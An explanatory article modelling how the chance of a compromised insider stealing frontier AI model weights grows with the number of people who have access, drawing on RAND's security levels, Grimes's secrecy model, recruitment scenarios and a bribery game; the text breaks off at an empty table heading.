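# How the chance of a compromised insider grows with the number of people who can reach AI model weights

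## The question and the basic calculation

Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. A developer adjusts them during training until the model performs well, then stores them as files. Anyone with a copy of those files can run the model without the developer. At companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, some employees and contractors can reach the files, and greed, conviction or fear might lead any of them to make a copy. How likely is a group of a given size to contain such a person, and how does that likelihood change as the group grows?

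A thief needs only one copy of the weights, because they hold nearly everything that made the model expensive. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of processor-years and a reported $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, according to figures gathered by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. To run the finished model, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Whoever holds it can retrain it to remove the safety measures, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI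 Model Use*.

Weights are also unusually concentrated for a secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them, as a single digital object, with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can be given away in a short conversation. If one person gets the weights out, there is little left to steal. But the files run to terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy than of stopping an engineer from remembering a technique.

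### Insiders and how they become compromised

An insider is a person whose job or contract gives them access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts people who used to have access and people who only know about the organisation's resources. The threats it covers include carelessness, such as losing a storage device or mistyping an email address. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. A compromised insider, by contrast, is malicious, coerced or recruited, and so is willing or forced to act against the organisation.

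Malicious insiders act on their own account, whether they took the job planning to do so or were moved later by a grievance or temptation. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a nuclear facility in Podolsk, Russia, for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, describes his case and also gives a clear example of coercion. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help them take £26 million from the Northern Bank. No background check would have flagged either manager, since neither had done anything wrong.

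In recruitment, an outsider wins the insider over with money or a shared cause. RAND notes that Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, was recruited through her opposition to US policy towards Central America. Recruiters can lie about who they work for and tailor the story to the target's beliefs, so a recruited employee may sincerely think they are helping a good cause.

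The routes sometimes overlap. An intelligence service can train an agent before getting him hired, and he is then both recruited and malicious from the start. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union. The overlap doesn't affect a first calculation, because each route ends with a member of the group who is not acting for the organisation.

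### From one person to many

The access pool, n, is the number of people who can reach the weights. The per-person rate, p, is the chance that a given person in the pool becomes compromised within a year. The easiest way to find the chance of at least one compromise in that year is to calculate the chance of none and subtract it from 1.

One person gets through one year uncompromised with chance 1 − p. If what happens to one person has no bearing on what happens to another, the chances multiply, and all n people get through the year with chance (1 − p)^n. Over T years the same people make up nT person-years, one person-year being one person holding access for one year. The chance that nobody becomes compromised in all that time is (1 − p)^(nT). What remains is the chance of at least one:

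1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

When npT is small, this is very close to npT, so for a small pool and a short period one can just multiply n, p and T. The table uses p = 1 in 10,000, which is a round number for illustration and not an estimate for any company.

| People with access (n) | Simple multiplication, one year (np) | Exact chance, one year | Exact chance, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
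| 500 | 5% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 39% | 78% |

Over one year, the risk grows almost tenfold from 50 people to 500, nearly in proportion to headcount. From 500 to 5,000 it grows only eightfold, and over three years that same increase in headcount raises it less than sixfold. The curve is nearly straight at first and then flattens. Simple multiplication would give 150% for 5,000 people over three years, but a probability cannot exceed 100%.

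The chance of having at least one compromised insider flattens as the pool grows because an extra person can change the outcome only if everyone else has stayed loyal, which is less likely in a big pool. The first person adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the 5,001st adds about 0.006. This flattening should not reassure the company much, because the expected number of compromised people, npT, keeps growing in proportion to the pool. With 5,000 people over three years, it is 1.5.

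The one-year chance of at least one compromised insider reaches one half when (1 − p)^n = 1/2, or at about n = 0.69/p (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). That is roughly 6,900 people if p is 1 in 10,000, and 690 if p is 1 in 1,000.

The risk grows with time just as it does with headcount. Five hundred people over ten years make 5,000 person-years, which carry the same 39% risk as 5,000 people over one year. Yet for the group of 500, the chance of a new compromise on any given day is only about 1 in 7,300. Sagan makes the same point in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), saying that insider threats are improbable from day to day but highly probable over time.

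Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used nearly the same calculation to estimate how long a large conspiracy could keep its secret. He calculates the chance of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^n, but then uses it in a second formula as if it were the average number of leaks per year. This makes no practical difference for small pools, but it understates the risk for large ones. With 5,000 people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year, it gives about 33% for one year instead of 39%. The result for one year can never exceed about 63%, however many people are involved, while the version with nT in the exponent has no such ceiling.

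Grimes's estimates of p also show how much the calculated risk depends on it. He worked backwards from three exposed scandals and got minimum rates from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. For 500 people, that range gives a yearly risk of 0.2% to 12%. These rates cover any leak of a secret, including accidental ones, so they do not carry over directly to stealing weights.

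### Compromise, attempt and success

The formula gives the chance that someone in the pool becomes compromised, not the chance that someone tries to take the weights or succeeds. A recruited employee may lose their nerve or never receive the order, and a block on large file transfers may stop one who does try.

Much of the literature doesn't separate these, partly because of its vocabulary. Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, surveyed the definitions in use and found that "insider" usually describes a person's standing, such as their access and trust, while "insider threat" usually refers to an action, such as misusing that access. A compromised insider who has not yet acted falls between the two. Delaney and Maheshwari's guide splits insider risk into motive, means and opportunity. Compromise mostly supplies the motive, since even a coerced person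 has a motive of a sort, and an attempt succeeds only if the person also has the means and the opportunity.

RAND asked experts to score how feasible various attacks were, and an attack counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps remained. A high score for bribery therefore does not mean that the attacker ends up with a copy of the weights. RAND also warned that its scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if there are many operations. This is the same "at least one" calculation, with attempts in place of people.

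The chances of the three events multiply. If, for illustration, half of compromised insiders try to take the weights and a fifth of those who try succeed, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of compromise per person becomes a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of successful theft. A pool of 500 then has a 0.5% yearly risk of theft, compared with a 4.9% yearly chance of at least one compromise. The risk curve keeps its shape, but a pool of 500 has about the same theft risk as a pool of 50 would have if every compromise led to theft.

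Adding people can raise the chance that at least one is compromised while lowering the chance of a successful theft. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards at nuclear sites can increase the risks they are meant to reduce, in part because a larger force is more likely to include somebody working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted this but added that a very small group may not have enough people to keep two present at every critical task.

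### What the formula takes for granted

The disagreements are about the assumptions, not the multiplication. The calculation assumes that the same rate of compromise applies to everyone, that compromises are independent between people and between years, and that the number of people with access is known.

The assumption of a single rate is the easiest of these to relax. If people's rates differ, the total risk is roughly the sum of their individual rates. Suppose that in a pool of 500, ten people each have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 490 each have 1 in 100,000. The total risk is about 1.5% a year. Removing the 490 would cut it to 1%, while removing the ten would cut it to 0.5%, so a headcount alone can be badly misleading. The rate may also change with the size of the pool. Bunn worried that pressure to hire guards quickly would weaken background checks, and he cited some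 evidence of this at US nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If doubling a small pool also raised everyone's rate by half, the risk would triple.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Suppose a hostile intelligence service has a one in ten chance of targeting the company this year, and each employee's chance of compromise is 1 in 1,000 if it does and zero if it doesn't. Each person's overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. With 50 people, the risk of at least one compromise barely changes, from 0.50% to 0.49%. With 5,000, it drops from 39% to 9.9%, because compromises are concentrated in the years when the company is targeted. But in a pool of 500, the same clustering raises the chance of two or more compromised people in one year from 0.12% to 0.9%, which matters a great deal to a company that relies on two people to approve anything sensitive. Bunn and Sagan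 report that conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. The Northern Bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together, and the thieves took two managers' families hostage. The formula also doesn't account for an attacker who picks out the most approachable person in the building.

The years may not be independent either. The formula gives each person the same risk in their first year as in their fifteenth, an assumption that Grimes, in his later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls memoryless. But an agent placed by a foreign service is compromised on arrival, so the risk of admitting one depends on how many people the company has hired into the pool, not on how long they stay. A company with high turnover could keep n constant and still let in many more placed agents than a company with low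 turnover.

Outsiders mostly do not know n, which depends on whether one counts the people with formal permission or everyone who could in practice get in. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report, mainly to regulators in confidence, approximately how many employees and contractors have each level of access, with access to the weights as a separate level. An error in n also causes an error in p, the rate per person, when someone estimates p from past cases. For the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as keepers of the secret, knowing that far fewer were likely to have been told. If the true number was 3,000, the rate per person was ten times what he calculated.

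## The case that each added person adds risk

An attacker who wants the weights needs to compromise only one person in the access pool. On this view, the first step is to shrink the pool. Background checks might lower the per-person rate, p, but the company cannot easily measure p before or after, whereas it can count the people with access and remove some. It can also estimate the proportional reduction in risk without knowing p, because halving the pool roughly halves the total risk as long as that risk is small, whether p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

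### Why loyal employees count too

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 kinds of attack and groups those that target people instead of machines under "human intelligence". Attackers can bribe or extort individual employees, or get their own candidates hired. They can also put pressure on the company through its investors or get access from its leaders, and giving fewer people access to the weights would do little to prevent these last two.

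An attacker can disguise a bribe, for example as payment for trying out a new product, and the employee might never realise that anything was wrong. Extortion can start with an attacker persuading an employee to copy one unimportant file. The attacker then says this was a serious breach and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps helping.

RAND thinks even minor criminals are capable of extortion, since they can find out where a person lives and threaten violence. States can also jail people or their relatives. Getting an agent hired costs more, and RAND associates it with capable attackers such as states. But an intelligence service doesn't have to train a new agent for every target, because many employers look for similar things in applicants. It can send someone it trained years before. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible human-intelligence attacks are,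 but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

A smaller pool also helps against attackers who never speak to an employee. The breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, began with out-of-date media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix for the flaw had come out. p does not include cases like this, because the employee was not a compromised insider. Each person with access has accounts and devices that an outsider could take over to reach the weights, and removing that person's access closes those routes too. The formula therefore understates the benefit of a smaller pool.

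### How many people should have access

RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Who may reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Relevant employees, including the whole development team |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access |
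| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Level 3 limits carry over |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Level 3 limits carry over |

Limits on the number of people with access first appear at level 3 because levels 1 and 2 are not designed to stop insiders. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Access expires unless it is renewed, which should stop people who no longer need it from accumulating.

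These limits are fixed numbers of people, not shares of the workforce. For the security team, RAND asks for at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. If a company grew from 2,000 employees to 4,000, its required security team would double from 100 to 200, but the limit on how many people can copy the weights would stay at 20.

If the three groups don't overlap, they total 170 people. With p at 1 in 10,000, again only an illustration, the chance that at least one of them is a compromised insider in a given year is 1.7%. For a development team of 1,000, it would be 9.5%.

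RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 are informed judgements, not calculations from a rate of betrayal, so a company cannot recalculate them with its own figures. RAND arrived at its recommendations by consulting experts repeatedly and looking for compromises where they disagreed. Only two of the 32 people it interviewed were insider-threat specialists. The experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut access aggressively, for example to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth it.

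Limits on how much data each person can take out also protect less as more people get access. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher to take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but 50 people working together, or one hacker in control of 50 accounts, would need only 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that a useful copy could be a tenth of the full size or smaller, which would cut the 20 months to two or less. It therefore recommends a fixed limit on the number of accounts as well as on the output of each.

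Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting the techniques behind a model. Each person learns only what their work requires, and few places hold the complete picture. This reduces the damage from a betrayal even if it doesn't make one less likely. Suppose 1,000 employees all know ten valuable techniques. One traitor can give away all ten. If the company splits the employees into ten groups that each know one technique, a traitor is just as likely but can give away only one. Weights are harder to divide up. RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities, so companies have to rely more on keeping people away from the files.

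*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. Its top ten priorities do not include reducing the number of people with access. Confidential computing, which protects data inside secure hardware while a program uses it, ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Both could let employees work with a model without being able to copy its weights, which would reduce the number of people with access without taking anyone off the job. The agenda also calls for vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, which would lower p instead of n.

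### What a cut achieves

If each person with access independently has probability p of being compromised, adding the nth person raises the chance of at least one compromise by p(1 − p)^(n−1), because the newcomer changes the outcome only if none of the other n − 1 is compromised. When np is small, this increase is close to p.

To see what halving the pool does, let s be the chance that half of it gets through the year without a compromise. The whole pool then gets through with chance s², so its risk is 1 − s², while the risk for the half is 1 − s. Dividing one by the other shows that 1/(1 + s) of the original risk remains. When s is close to 1, that is about half. When s is close to 0, it is nearly all of it. With p at 1 in 10,000, the results for one year are:

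| Cut in the pool | Risk before | Risk after | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 50 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 500 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 51% |
| 10,000 to 5,000 | 63% | 39% | 62% |
| 50,000 to 25,000 | 99.3% | 92% | 92% |

Cutting access still reduces risk in a very large organisation, though the last row seems to suggest it isn't worth doing. The cut from 50,000 people to 25,000 lowers the expected number of compromised people from 5 to 2.5, and the company cares more about theft than about disloyalty as such. If one compromise in ten leads to a successful theft, as in the earlier illustration, the same cut lowers the yearly chance of theft from 39% to 22%. The curve for theft flattens at a much larger number of people than the curve for compromise, because the rate per person is lower.

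Even a small pool can be on the flat part of the curve if p is high enough. If p is 1 in 100, cutting the pool from 500 people to 250 lowers the yearly chance of at least one compromise only from 99% to 92%. The company would have to cut the pool to about 70 people to lower that chance to 50%, and even with 20 people it would be 18%. If p is that high, the experts who wanted a pool in the low tens have a strong case, and even a pool that small may be too large.

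### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The closest published model to this view is the one Grimes built to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. If N people share a secret and any one of them can expose it, he puts the chance that it has come out after t years at:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Besides PRISM, Grimes estimated p from the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and from a scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI. He assumed each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, then solved the formula for p.

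| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Minimum p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest of these rates, which favored the conspirators. Even so, he found that keeping the chance of exposure below 5% for five years limited a secret to about 2,500 people. The limit was 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century.

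The three rates are too far apart for a company to set its own access limit in the same way. With RAND's limit of 100 people, the chance of exposure would stay below 5% for about 125 years at the PRISM rate but would pass 5% in just over two years at the FBI rate.

The original paper also contained an error about groups that change in size. Grimes wanted to allow for conspirators dying off, but he applied the number still alive at a given moment to the whole period up to then. In one example with 5,000 conspirators, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, as though a leak could be undone when the people who might have leaked were dead. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers were discussing a "basic mathematical flaw" by the start of February. A month later Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk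 from each moment, using the number of people at that moment:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from the start to the present

His results for groups of constant size stayed the same. He had written that the chance of exposure for a single event with ageing conspirators passed 5% at around 650 participants. The corrected figure was about 1,328 participants over ten years.

The correction matters for AI companies because their access pools also change. Suppose 1,000 people have access for two years and the company then cuts the pool to 100 for a third year. That adds up to 2,100 person-years, and with p at 1 in 10,000, the chance that somebody became compromised is nearly one in five. The uncorrected method would treat the pool as if it had always held 100 people, which gives 300 person-years and a chance of only 3%. Cutting access lowers the risk from that day on, but it does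 not remove any copy of the weights that someone has already made.

### What three exposed scandals can show

Grimes calibrated his model only on secrets that came out, so his estimate of p may be too high. He acknowledged this but argued that the true value was probably higher than his estimate, because his other assumptions, such as the deliberately high headcounts, were very cautious.

That answer depends on a guess about how many secrets never came out. If there had been ten programmes like PRISM, each with 30,000 people and six years of secrecy, and only one had been exposed, the estimate of p would fall to about a seventh of his figure. With a hundred such programmes, it would fall much further. His "minimum" also assumes that exposure had at least an even chance of happening by the time it did, but a single early leak could simply be bad luck.

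It is also unclear how closely public exposure is related to recruitment. Snowden, Peter Buxtun in the Tuskegee case and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI all exposed their organisations' conduct. Whitehurst first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the forensic tests. Someone who steals weights for a foreign government has good reason to keep quiet, and the theft might never become public. People may also be more willing to expose what they see as wrongdoing than to hand over a trade secret, or less willing, since exposing wrongdoing brings no bribe. Grimes's p could therefore be too high or too low for weights.

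Grimes's cases don't show any effect of headcount, which is a more basic problem for anyone citing him in support of smaller pools. PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years, so his method gives both groups the same φ, about 0.12 a year, although he counted 30,000 people in one and 500 in the other. The FBI's rate per person came out 60 times higher because he then spread φ over the people in each group. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people, has a lower φ than the FBI case with 500. Grimes assumed that each extra person adds an independent chance of exposure, and three such different scandals could not have tested that. A proper test would compare groups of different sizes guarding similar secrets, including secrets that nobody gave away.

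## The case that attackers' choices matter more than headcount

Grimes's model, like the basic formula, treats every person with access as a separate chance of something going wrong. A foreign intelligence service instead decides how much effort a company is worth, picks some people to approach, and stops when the danger of exposure gets too high. On this view, the size of the access pool matters less than whom the attackers choose and how many people they risk approaching, and a company that states want to steal from should plan as if it already had a compromised insider.

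### Who thinks the insider is already there

The boldest claim comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that he was 90% sure China already had spies in both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that he said people inside the labs talk about it, sometimes as a joke, but that he pointed to no particular employee and admitted he was not a specialist in security procedures. Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

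Money probably doesn't explain what Coxon said, since he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. But the claim does help his wider argument that American companies should slow down, because they lose less by doing so if China can steal any advance whenever it likes.

Coxon's 90% figure is about the companies as a whole, and it can't simply be applied to the people who can reach the weights. In a company of 5,000 employees, a 90% chance of at least one spy requires a rate of about one spy per 2,200 people, if the cases are independent. A pool of 100 people drawn at random from that company would then have only a 4.5% chance of containing one. The real chance would be higher, because a spy would try to get into the pool.

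"Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," said Randy Watt, who runs a consulting firm that assesses security threats for companies, in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in October 2026. He was commenting after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. Watt sells threat assessments, and the article gives no data to support his rule of thumb.

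*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes a qualitative argument. It states that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party uses people's family and financial ties to mainland China to obtain intelligence, including from US citizens. If that is right, a state has a means of putting pressure on many of a company's employees, but the company still can't infer how many have given in or whether a particular person has. Ana Montes and Kim Philby both betrayed their own countries, so a company that looked only at nationality would miss people like them.

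Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious than his former employee. In 2025 he said he was sure people were trying to steal AI companies' secrets and that "they may be succeeding", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*. He was talking about algorithmic secrets, some only a few lines of code, not model weights.

All of these are opinions, some better informed than others. The nearest thing to evidence is a sentence in the document Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, quotes Anthropic as writing that people using false identities have already sought jobs there, and that it expects more of them. Companies put every risk they can think of into these filings, as a finance professor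 pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but most of those risks concern the future, while these applications have already happened. They don't show that anyone succeeded in getting in, and some of the applicants may have wanted only a salary.

### What the companies do about it

OpenAI's training sessions describe a spy who brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own, and asks about work. According to Mint, the company also warns staff about people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or use romance to get close to a target. It tells them to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised, and not to wear the company's logo outside the office. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. These are teaching scenarios and aren't evidence that a spy has ever approached an OpenAI employee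 at a playground.

The companies have also been hiring people with intelligence and law-enforcement backgrounds. Revelio Labs, which tracks job advertisements, told Reuters that counter-intelligence hiring is new at frontier AI companies and that most salaries run from $200,000 to about $500,000 (The Straits Times, *Help wanted*). OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, says Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

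Anthropic had announced some of this in 2025, when it said it would search its offices for hidden devices, introduce several levels of clearance and reward employees for reporting risks (NBC Los Angeles, *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*).

Spending on this scale shows that the companies take the threat seriously. But a company with something so valuable to lose would hire these people whether or not it had a spy, so an outsider can't tell from the spending whether it has one.

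A company can sensibly plan for a compromised insider without believing that it probably has one. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a $1 billion loss whenever an insider would otherwise steal the weights. The safeguard is worth up to $50 million if the chance of such an insider is 5%, and up to $900 million if it is 90%. Most monitoring and approval rules cost far less than $50 million, so the case for them hardly depends on whether Coxon is right.

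Headcount still matters when a company plans for an existing insider. If exactly one person in a pool is compromised and the company removes half the pool at random, it has an even chance of removing that person. With five compromised people, the chance of removing them all is only about 3%. A careful spy would also make sure the company considered them indispensable, so a real cut would probably work less well than a random one.

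### How many people an attacker can approach

A recruiter takes a risk with every approach, because the employee may go straight to the security team. Suppose each person accepts with chance a, and the attacker can make at most m approaches before somebody reports them. In a pool of n people the attacker can approach no more than n, so the number of approaches is whichever of m and n is smaller. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one person accepts is:

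1 − (1 − a)^min(m, n)

Suppose, for illustration, that each try has a 2% chance of compromising someone (a) and the attacker can try at most 20 people (m). The chance of at least one compromised insider is then 33% whether the pool has 20 people or 5,000, because the attacker gets only 20 tries either way.

The basic formula still describes insiders who volunteer without being recruited. The last column of the table adds these volunteers at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, assuming the attacker makes one round of 20 approaches that year.

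| People with access | Chance of a recruit | Chance of a recruit or a volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 50 | 33% | 34% |
| 500 | 33% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 60% |

Cutting the pool from 5,000 people to 500 removes a lot of risk, nearly all of it from volunteers, but cutting it from 500 to 50 removes almost none. The risk doesn't fall much further until the pool is below 20, the limit RAND sets for people who can copy the weights. With other values of a and m the flat stretch would lie elsewhere, but a company on it could put a great deal of effort into restricting access and barely reduce its risk.

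A lab would do better to get employees to report approaches. The number of people an attacker can approach, m, depends on how often those who refuse also tell someone. Suppose a fraction a of employees would agree, a fraction r of those who refuse report the approach, and the first report ends the operation. The attacker's chance of finding a recruit in a large pool is then a/(a + (1 − a)r). If a is 2%, that chance is 29% when one refuser in 20 reports the approach and 4% when half of them do. This is the best argument for security training, because employees who have heard an example, such as an approach by a stranger in a playground, are more likely to report one. No published figures show how much training changes r, however, and a patient recruiter can lower it by spending months on friendly conversation before asking for anything and dropping people who seem likely to report the request.

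The number of attackers matters as well. If three intelligence services each approach a different 20 people, the chance that at least one person accepts rises from 33% with one service to 70%. This requires a pool of at least 60 people. In a pool of 20, the services would be asking the same people, many of whom would give the same answer each time. A company targeted by several states therefore has more reason to keep its pool small than a company targeted by one.

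### When a larger pool gives a better choice

In this model, a larger pool helps a single attacker only by offering a better choice of targets, but that effect can be very large. Suppose one person in every hundred has a 20% chance of accepting, perhaps because of debts or an affair, and everyone else has a 1% chance. An attacker who approaches 20 people at random succeeds about 21% of the time, whatever the size of the pool. If the attacker knows who the vulnerable people are and starts the 20 approaches with them, the chance of success is 34% in a pool of 100, which has one vulnerable person, and 90% in a pool of 1,000, which has ten.

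So the case against worrying about headcount depends on attackers picking people badly. If they pick at random, giving one more person access adds no risk of recruitment, whether that person is the 21st or the 2,000th. But a big pool is nearly as dangerous as the basic formula implies, or more so, if attackers pick well. Real attackers are presumably somewhere in between. Watt told the Wall Street Journal that they may look for personal secrets to blackmail people with, and a former CIA officer who now works for the security firm Control Risks told Reuters that she teaches executives to spot "chance" encounters at gyms and coffee shops. Both describe attackers who study a target before asking for anything.

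### A game of bribes

*Managing the Weakest Link* (Laszka, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) models a company that chooses its team knowing that an attacker will choose a target. In this two-player game, Alice, a project manager, must pick k of her N qualified employees to share a secret with. Eve, a spy who wants the secret, picks one employee to bribe and the size of the bribe without knowing who is on the team.

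Each employee has a price. Neither player knows it exactly, but both know how likely it is to be above or below any given amount. If the employee Eve picks is on the team and the bribe is at least that person's price, Eve gains the value of the secret, S, minus the bribe, and Alice loses S. Otherwise Eve loses the bribe and Alice loses nothing.

Alice does better by picking the team at random, with higher odds for people who are harder to bribe, than by always picking the k most trustworthy people, because Eve can work out who those people are. Laszka and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing only their own. They found that either Alice can make bribery unprofitable, or she must give every qualified employee some chance of being on the team, including the least trustworthy. In the second case, Eve's best possible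 profit is the same from every employee whose place on the team is uncertain.

Their clearest result is for prices spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. Eve's expected profit changes at a constant rate as she raises the bribe from an employee's lowest possible price to the highest, so a bribe in between is never better than both extremes. She should offer either the highest price, h, which always works on someone who knows the secret, or nothing. If the chance that the employee is on the team is q, offering h gives her an expected profit of qS − h, so she leaves the employee alone when q is below h/S.

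Alice would like to keep each employee's q below their h/S, but the chances have to add up to k because she needs k people. She can do this only if k is smaller than the sum of all the employees' values of h/S, in which case Eve bribes nobody and the secret is safe. If k is larger than that sum, Eve always bribes somebody, and the secret stays safe only if that person doesn't know it.

Suppose the weights are worth $200 million to a foreign service, roughly what Google's Gemini Ultra cost to train, and every employee's highest price is $2 million. Each h/S is then 1%, so with 1,000 qualified employees the secret is safe if fewer than ten of them know it. If the weights are worth $2 billion, even a team of one is unsafe. Extra pay or loyalty would raise the prices, but $2 million is already a generous estimate for many people, and a state might value a frontier model at much more than its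 training cost.

Once the team is too large to be safe, the chance that Eve gets the secret is k/N, the team's share of the qualified workforce, as long as Alice isn't certain to pick anyone in particular. With 170 people on the team out of 1,000, it is 17%. Doubling the team within the same workforce doubles the risk, so headcount matters in this game too. But a team of 340 hidden among 2,000 people would also face a 17% risk, because its share of the workforce is the same.

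Secrecy about who is on the team makes a bigger difference than either number. If Eve gets the list, she can pay the cheapest person on it, and in the example her chance of success rises from 17% to 100%. Telling employees not to wear OpenAI's logo is a mild form of the same protection, since it hides who works there but not which of them can reach the weights. To apply the game's result, a company would also have to keep access lists, internal directories and job titles from most of its own staff, because an employee who isn't on the team can still tell Eve who is.

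Oddly, Alice can sometimes lower her expected loss by telling more people than she needs to. This happens when the team is so large that some employees are certain to be on it. Adding people who would accept smaller bribes can tempt Eve to target them instead, even though they may be less likely to know the secret. A state that doesn't mind what a bribe costs would have no reason to prefer these cheaper targets, so no company should rely on this effect.

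In the game, Eve approaches only one person because she wants to stay hidden, an assumption Laszka and colleagues name as a limitation. If she could approach 20 people at random and 1% of the workforce were on the team, she would have about an 18% chance of reaching at least one team member. They also treat trustworthiness as the only consideration in choosing a team. In practice, a company can't pick the engineers who run its training clusters at random, and anyone who has worked with them can guess who they are. The paper's results come from proofs and numerical examples, not from data on real bribes. The game therefore explains why secrecy about access can be worth more than a smaller team, but it can't show how much secrecy a real company could achieve.

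### When one rate does not fit everyone

Attackers' choices also call into question the basic formula's assumption that everyone has the same rate, p. Some departures from that assumption don't change the result. If people's rates differ but the company draws people at random, the chance of at least one compromise is exactly the same as if everyone had the average rate. Suppose one person in a hundred has a yearly rate of 1% and everyone else has a rate of zero. The average is 1 in 10,000, and a random pool of 500 has the familiar 4.9% risk. The pool may include more or fewer than the expected five risky people, but the risk averaged over those possibilities is still 4.9%.

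Uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares does not balance out. It has the same effect as the earlier example of an intelligence service that might or might not target the company. Nobody knows how well such services' methods work on AI researchers, and the answer affects the whole pool at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 9.1 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the results are different:

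| People with access | One-year risk if p is known to be 1 in 10,000 | One-year risk if p is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
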